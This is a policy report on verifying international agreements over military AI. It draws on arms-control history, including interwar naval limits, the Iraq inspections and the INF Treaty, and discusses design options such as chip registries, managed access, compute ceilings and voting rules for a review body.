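λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together save by having a deal. W is the cheating state's payoff once it has the new weapons, V is its payoff if it is caught and punished, k is the cost of arming, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the most the cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. If a state can build a decisive weapon quickly, the other state needs a higher τ.

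Greater openness (a higher τ) may also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war, and at some point that state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If it reaches that point before monitoring is good enough to deter cheating, no level of openness will satisfy both states. But if inspectors learn only whether the state is cheating, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat. Coe and Vaynman get similar results when both states can arm.

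Suppose, for example, that a state would gain 6 units by cheating and lose 10 if caught. To deter it, inspectors need at least a 0.6 chance of catching the state, because at that chance the expected penalty equals the gain (0.6 × 10 = 6). Suppose also that the deal is worth 5 units to the state before subtracting the harm from exposing its secrets.

- If exposure costs 10 times the square of the detection chance, the cost is 10 × 0.36 = 3.6, and the deal holds.
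- If exposure costs 10 times the detection chance, the cost is 10 × 0.6 = 6, and the deal fails.

The case where exposure does less harm might be a stand-alone factory, and the case where it does more might be a workshop inside a secret base. A penalty of 15 would make the second deal workable, because a detection chance of 0.4 would then be enough and the harm from exposure would be only 4.

Most of the five explanations fit this calculation, though daily contact among officials has no obvious place in it. Outside penalties and scarce inputs make the consequences of being caught worse. When the things being inspected can be counted, inspectors can have the same chance of detection while seeing less. A shared enemy makes exposure less dangerous, because an ally is unlikely to use what it learns for an attack.

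### Evidence from battleships, Iraq and missiles

Coe and Vaynman look for this trade-off in three settings that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought inspecting the number of ships or the size of their guns was "clearly unnecessary". But factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers.

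Inspectors could have checked factories and depots, but Britain did not want them to. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some of its stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. British ministers also feared that France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it. Britain's opposition to inspection was therefore another obstacle to the League's disarmament conference, besides the Franco-German quarrel over armies, because even a perfect formula for land forces would have needed inspectors.

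Iraq is the most troubling case. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors until the 2003 war. The sites it guarded most closely included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that protected him. That service had also hidden the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to visit. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence of hidden weapons.

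The missile talks of the 1980s show that negotiators can sometimes get around the problem by redesigning inspections. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The 1987 treaty had narrower inspections. The Americans had devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership had also concluded that its generals were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment.

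Other scholars blame domestic politics for most failures of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements because neither side dares to accept the inspections that would satisfy the hawks. This is persuasive for the cases above but probably too simple as a general rule, since Stalin wanted a bomb in 1946 regardless of what inspectors might have seen.

Military AI looks more like the aircraft of 1932 than the battleships of 1922. Coe and Vaynman similarly say that warships should be easier to limit without inspections than cyber weapons, because warships are large and look different from civilian ships. A big data centre is also hard to hide, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that finding one falls far short of knowing what it is doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres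 away from sensitive military sites, which would help verify training but not a targeting system in use at a headquarters.

The trade-off is probably harsher for a reviewing body than for an arms inspector. An inspector checking a limit needs to know only whether the state has exceeded it, but a body that can send back a plan for a targeting system has to know what the system is for, how well it works and where it fails, all of which an enemy would also want to know. An international staff could in principle keep this information secret, but the penetration of the Iraq inspections gives states a reason to doubt that it would.

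### Why states hand over authority at all

Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, finds that almost half of all international agreements delegate authority to international bodies in some form. States most often delegate the settlement of disputes, frequently to an existing court or arbitration tribunal. They give up much less control this way than they would by letting outsiders alter their military plans.

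Abbott and Snidal (1998), in *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations*, attribute the appeal of such bodies to centralisation and independence. A single body can do work that would be awkward for dozens of governments to do together, and its independence from them can make its findings easier to accept. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, add that a body that monitors promises makes them more credible and can fill gaps in an agreement without new negotiations.

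The main drawback for states is a loss of control. Bradley and Kelley quote a later article by Abbott and Snidal, in which this loss ranges from an unwelcome result on one issue, to losing authority over a whole subject, to deeper intrusions on sovereignty. Bradley and Kelley expect authority to shift most where a body can make binding rules that take effect without each state's ratification, or where a court's rulings apply directly in domestic law. A power to amend military programmes would be a power to make such binding rules, and governments are least willing to accept that power in military matters.

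The cases also differ in who receives the authority. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, distinguish delegation, in which states empower an international staff or court, from pooling, in which they decide together and may give up their vetoes. The IAEA does both, since its inspectors gather the evidence and its Board votes on it by majority. The Joint Commission on Iran relied on pooling and left the inspections to the IAEA. A government might let international staff examine its AI programme and still insist on a veto over what happens next. It could also accept a vote among governments but refuse to admit the staff, which would leave the voters with little evidence, as happened in the WEU with French nuclear weapons.

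A body without binding authority can sometimes be more useful than one with it. Bradley and Kelley point out that states may be readier to use a body whose decisions do not bind them. The shipping council of 1918 changed more by making requests than the WEU did through its power to hold a binding vote on nuclear stocks, which it never used. But Britain had ships it could withhold, so the difference may come from British leverage as much as from the two bodies' legal powers.

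### Limits of the comparison

Ten cases are too few to tell five explanations apart, particularly when the explanations tend to occur together. In 1918 the Allies had a common enemy, a shortage of ships, a subject officials could count, and colleagues who trusted one another. Nobody knows how the shipping council would have done with only three of these. The cases are also not fully independent. Later bodies sometimes worked like earlier ones because the same people, such as Monnet, helped design them.

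The cases were also chosen because they resemble the kind of body this report considers, one with some authority over national military plans. Koremenos (2009), in *The Continent of International Law*, complains that research on international cooperation long relied on case studies that scholars had picked to illustrate their theories, and draws a random sample of agreements instead. A random sample would contain very few bodies of this kind. Lippert's larger set is also selective, because it includes only agreements that entered into force and so omits every failed negotiation.

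Most of the ten bodies were Western, and three of the alliance bodies did their main work during a world war. China took part in only a few. Much of the evidence on the most successful bodies comes from insiders such as Salter, Hall and Ismay, who had reason to think well of them. None of the bodies reviewed software, which a state can copy or change far faster than it can build a ship.

The last column of the table may also understate these bodies' influence. A ministry that expects objections may trim its plan before submitting it, and the records would then show no change.

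## Design options for a body that reviews military AI programmes

None of those ten bodies had to examine software, so the founders of a body for military AI would have to combine parts from several. They would need to settle who belongs to it, what it examines, what states hand over, who reads the plans, how members decide and what happens to a state that refuses to cooperate. These choices constrain one another. For example, a body that includes rivals will probably see less of each programme than a body of allies would.

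### Members

A review body limited to allies could start soonest, because NATO governments already exchange classified plans and each has a practical interest in whether another's targeting system would recognise its own vehicles. But it would leave out the countries whose programmes worry the allies most. It could also push members to build more military AI, as NATO's capability targets tend to do.

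A commission of the United States and China would need only two signatures and would cover the two countries that lead in frontier AI. It would leave out Russia, Israel, Ukraine and Türkiye, and both members would worry about a third country catching up while they held back.

A body open to every state would have the most legitimacy, but it would take the longest to negotiate, and its staff would hold the secrets of states that spy on one another. Ansari (2026), in the feasibility study *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, recommends starting with domestic rules, then moving to bilateral agreements and finally a treaty. Ansari says nuclear governance developed in this order, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 came four years before the first Soviet-American limits on nuclear arsenals. Starting with two countries may still be sensible, because a treaty that left out either of them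 would restrain little.

### Uses or inputs

Rules on how militaries use AI address what people fear most, such as an AI system with a role in launching nuclear weapons or a drone that picks its own human targets. Compliance is hard to check because two physically identical drones can run different software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* focuses on general-purpose AI and treats autonomous weapons as a separate target for regulation.

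Inputs such as chips, electricity and training runs are easier to count, but counting them reveals little about what a model will do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, covers activities that use thousands of high-end chips for months, and acknowledges that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military tasks.

The founders would also have to agree on a limit on training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling frontier AI. Four of them would forbid training above a set limit, and these limits range from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a thousandfold difference.

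An agreement could also limit research, since better algorithms can make up for fewer chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check such limits, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, and says that some are not ready to use. It seems very unlikely that a state would let foreign inspectors search its military laboratories under warrant.

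### What states submit and how they keep secrets

Before signing any contracts, the state could submit as little as a data centre's location, chip count, power supply and opening date. A fuller submission would add the purpose of each system, the planned training runs, the test procedures and the rules for human approval. The fullest would include the model itself, which few states would give to an ally and none would give to a rival, because the recipient could copy and run it.

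A state that does not want to disclose a file can instead give the body a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that works like a fingerprint. The hash does not reveal the file's contents, but the state can use it later to prove that it has not changed a test plan or swapped one model for another.

Managed access, which the OPCW already uses at converted weapons factories, could also work in a data centre. The inspectors and the host would agree on the questions beforehand. Inspectors could count the chips and read serial numbers while the host covered the screens. Both sides would examine any sensors before installation. The readings could go to a small on-site computer cluster, guarded by both sides, that would release only an answer, such as whether the recorded work matched the declaration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists small clusters of this kind among the technology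 that engineers still have to build.

One encouraging precedent is START I, the treaty that limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in its first few years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The draft would gather most AI chips in declared, monitored facilities so that inspectors would have fewer places to visit.

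Managed access works best for questions with a short answer, such as whether a building holds more than 40,000 chips. It does little to protect secret information when reviewers ask whether a targeting system mistakes ambulances for trucks, because they need that information to answer the question.

### What reviewers can check in 2026

Ansari rates each hardware method on a four-step scale from usable now to speculative. The methods a treaty would need most are generally the least ready. The table applies these ratings, with evidence from other studies, to the questions a reviewer of a military programme would ask.

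| Question | Method | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a large data centre? | Satellite images and power records | Usable for sites above about 10 megawatts |
| How many chips does it hold? | Inspection on site | Usable now |
| Where are the country's other chips? | Registry and location signals | Near-term, with partial commercial use |
| Is the site training a model? | Power and current sensors | Promising in small tests |
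| How much computing did a run use? | Counters built into chips | Needs research and development |
| Did the declared run produce this model? | Cryptographic training records | Needs research and development |
| Did the state run the tests it reported? | Witnessed tests, or proofs from secure chips | The first is possible now, the second needs development |
| What is the software for? | Documents, interviews and demonstrations | No agreed measurement |

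Ten megawatts is roughly the power drawn by 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites of this size, chiefly from satellite images of their cooling equipment, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect. This threshold comes from a single open analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Company and sales records also help. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, which is a good start for a register but leaves 4.5 million unaccounted for.

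Belfield would give every advanced chip a unique number and track it through a registry and random audits. Timing a chip's replies to signals from known servers can also show roughly where it is. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia already has a tool that verifies the identity and location of chips, and said on 30 November that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use it. The company said the tool covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The results are for audits by the US Commerce Department, so Beijing would be unlikely to treat them as neutral evidence.

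Sensors outside a chip may be able to show what kind of work it is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current of one Nvidia chip during permitted work, then flagged at least 99.9% of the intervals in which it was doing prohibited training. For whole data centres, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses model-generated power data because real measurements were not available. Nobody has yet shown that the method works at a site with tens of thousands of chips.

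The stronger methods will take years. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. AI may speed up the design work, but owners would still have to replace millions of older chips. Secure areas on existing chips, which might one day prove that a state ran a particular test, do not yet work across the many chips used in a large training run. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, and classified research may be further along.

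None of these methods establishes what a piece of software is for. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts missiles, which experts can measure against objective standards, with AI systems, for which no comparable test exists. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have not produced evidence that all experts would accept as conclusive. The same language model can summarise supply reports or rank targets, depending on its instructions and the systems it connects to. A witnessed test covers only one version of the software and one set of cases. A reviewer can confirm a data centre's size with some confidence, but has to rely on the government's own account for much of how the centre will be used.

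### Who reviews and who decides

National delegates know their own countries' programmes and can get changes made at home, as the shipping officials did in 1918. They also have strong reasons to protect their own country and to study other countries' programmes. Independent staff are more impartial, but most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) argues that countries without frontier AI laboratories make better verifiers, because they have no companies to favour and little use for a rival's methods. It proposes Australia, which has no frontier models but has long experience of monitoring nuclear tests. It concedes that Beijing would not see an American ally as neutral. Teams of American and Chinese inspectors with a chair from a third country might be easier to accept. The two sides would watch each other,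 though they might often disagree in their reports.

The voting rule matters as much as the staff:

- **Consensus** protects every member, including the one under review.
- **Consensus minus one** works among many allies, but in a commission of two it would let each rival decide the other's programme.
- **Weighted votes** raise the question of what to count. Computing power would favour the United States, and population would favour China and India.
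- **Majority votes** can settle a dispute, but a great power that expects to lose them will probably not join.

A commission with two members needs a rule for disagreements. Each member can block the other's projects if both must approve a project before it starts, but neither can do so alone if projects may go ahead unless both object. The Joint Commission on Iran could hold up Iranian projects because they needed its approval before they could start.

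Voting can also get a blocked treaty text adopted, but the treaty may still not come into force. The Lowy Institute recounts that one state blocked the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996 because the negotiations required consensus, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. The treaty is still not in force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

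### Chips as a lever

In 1918 Britain could influence its allies' plans because they needed its ships. Advanced chips look like the closest modern equivalent. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them, and three firms make the high-speed memory they need. The American company Nvidia designs the leading AI chips. The US Commerce Department can allow or block exports of advanced chips without asking Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

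China can already replace part of this supply. Figures from the research firm IDC, in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026), cover the first half of 2026:

| Supplier | AI chips shipped in China | Share of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% |
| Four other Chinese makers | not given | 19% |

Nvidia's shipments had fallen by 44% in a year. By autumn, Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, estimated that Huawei's Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

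Unit sales overstate how far China has caught up. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reports Xu's admission that each Huawei chip is weaker than Nvidia's best and that domestic demand exceeds what the company can make. Chinese manufacturers still have no access to the most advanced lithography machines. The United States can therefore slow China's training of frontier models and make it more expensive, but a military programme that needs only tens of thousands of chips could probably get them from Chinese suppliers.

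Supplying chips also gives a country less leverage than supplying ships did. France and Italy needed a new voyage for every cargo, so Britain could reconsider its support each month, whereas a chip works for years after delivery. Ansari considers switches that could disable chips remotely to be technically unready, and politically speculative because importing countries would see them as a threat to their sovereignty.

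Washington has also already carried out much of its threat to withhold chips from China. Nvidia said in August that its revenue from Chinese data centres was close to zero. Offering access to chips as a reward would depend on American policy staying the same, which it has not. The Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to firms with Chinese ties by May 2026, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Despite these approvals, Nvidia had stopped shipping the main model by November. Beijing makes Chinese companies seek permission to import Nvidia chips and promotes domestic ones.

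The larger difficulty is that the United States would control the chip designs used as leverage while its own programme was under review. Nobody could use them to put pressure on Washington, and China would have little reason to accept a body whose penalties fell only on China. China has some leverage through rare-earth minerals, whose export it restricted in 2025, but the two countries' ability to hurt each other's industries does not mean they have agreed on a penalty. In a US–China commission, the most believable penalty is that if one side breaks the limit, the other stops keeping it.

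This leverage may weaken further. Ansari estimates that the concentration of chip manufacturing could erode by about 2032, or by 2036 on a more optimistic view. The on-chip controls that depend on this concentration might not be widespread until about 2032 to 2034, even if development began now.

### Appeal, emergencies and exit

A government will want a way to appeal when it thinks the body's decision endangers its forces. A state gains by prolonging the appeal if its project continues in the meantime, but pausing the project lets a rival delay it by raising objections. A technical panel with a deadline of, say, 30 days could settle disputes over chip counts or test results, while heads of government would have to settle disputes over military need.

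An emergency exemption could let a state at war deploy a system at once if it notified the body within days. The exemption could lapse after three months unless the other members renewed it. The state would decide for itself whether there was an emergency, as commanders did under the Beauvais agreement in 1918, but it would have to declare the emergency to the other members. The exemption makes more sense for software in use than for a training cluster, which takes months to build and can seldom help in a sudden attack.

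Finke proposes a clause that would let a state withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Such clauses do not prevent disputes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has one, but the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from that treaty. Four months is fairly short notice, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. Longer notice would give other states more time to respond, but a state that fears falling behind may then refuse to join. Leaving out the clause would not prevent disputes either, because under the law of treaties a state may sometimes still claim a right to withdraw.

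### One programme under three designs

Suppose a hypothetical US programme included a targeting system and a new military computing cluster. The system would use satellite and drone images to propose targets to 300 headquarters. Officers would approve every strike for the first two years. After that, drones that lost contact could attack vehicles without approval. The cluster would hold 60,000 chips equivalent to the H100 and draw about 60 megawatts. Its first training run would take 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would last about 96 days if each chip managed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second.

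In a confidential peer review among allies, the United States would show a small group of cleared allied officials the approval rules, the test results and what the cluster is for. These officials would learn more than either of the other bodies would. A Polish officer might notice that the system confuses Polish vehicles with Russian ones, and the Americans would want to fix that. The allies could recommend keeping human approval when drones lose contact, but they could not require it.

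If Washington refused, an ally could withhold its sensor data or forbid the unsupervised mode over its territory. This might change how the system works in Europe, but it would not affect the size of the cluster or give China any information that might reassure it.

**A US–China commission with a compute ceiling and managed access.** Under this option, the two countries have agreed that neither may have more than 40,000 H100-equivalent chips in military training clusters, and that the ceiling can be raised only if both consent. The American plan exceeds the ceiling by 20,000 chips, so Washington has to ask for Chinese consent or build a smaller cluster. Inspectors then count the chips and check that the power use fits a site of about 40 megawatts. They don't learn how well the targeting system works, and they have no say over the unsupervised mode.

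The 40,000-chip ceiling would lengthen the planned training run from 97 days to about 145, but it wouldn't prevent the run. To do that, the agreement would have to limit the number of operations in a run, which is much harder to measure until chips have reliable counters. If the United States built the larger cluster anyway, the commission could record the breach and China could abandon its own limit, which would be a real loss for a government that values Chinese restraint.

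**A treaty body could approve plans above a threshold.** Members must seek its approval for any military cluster of more than 10,000 chips and for any system that attacks without human authorisation. Independent staff examine the plans, and a board decides by a two-thirds majority in which the applicant does not vote. Suppose the United States applied for a cluster of 40,000 chips and a targeting system with an unsupervised mode. The staff would see the chip count, the stated purpose and the test procedures, and would watch the targeting system perform on test images. The board could then approve the cluster and send the targeting plan back until the United States removed the unsupervised mode.

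This is a full power to amend. The staff could check the condition on chips, but they could not rule out that a later software update had restored the unsupervised mode. If the United States refused to comply, the board could ask members to stop supplying it with chip-making equipment and memory, but US allies would probably hesitate. More likely, neither the United States nor China would join the treaty.

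### Objections and replies

Critics' concern that reviews leak secrets is reasonable, given that intelligence services penetrated the Iraq inspections. Managed access works well for checking chip counts and power readings, but not for assessing how a targeting system performs. It would be safer to leave performance to reviews among allies and give a body that includes rival states only the information it needs to check compliance with a limit.

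Review could also slow a country's defence. A data centre takes months to build, so a 60-day review could run alongside planning and procurement. Software is harder, because an army may need to update a drone within days of meeting a new kind of jamming. Requiring approval of every version would put soldiers at risk. The body could instead approve the software's permitted uses and test procedure, and require a new review only when one of those changed, though reviewers would then be less certain about versions they had not examined.

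Some opponents of autonomous weapons may object that approving such weapons would make them respectable. An official certificate would be useful to a manufacturer, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that an agreement can recognise a few countries' arsenals for decades. The founders could reduce the problem by banning some uses and having the body state only that a plan breaks no agreed limit. The objection would still carry some weight against a treaty body that approves weapons, but less against a ceiling, which permits nothing that governments cannot already build.

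The objection about power is partly about who would run the controls. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that monitoring could centralise information and power, and recommends limiting monitoring to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Ansari adds that incumbent companies could capture the regulators and that authoritarian governments could abuse the controls. Chips that run only when several governments approve would spread the power, but nobody has built a prototype. Until someone does, a body can avoid the worst of the danger by letting its inspectors count and report but not switch anything off.
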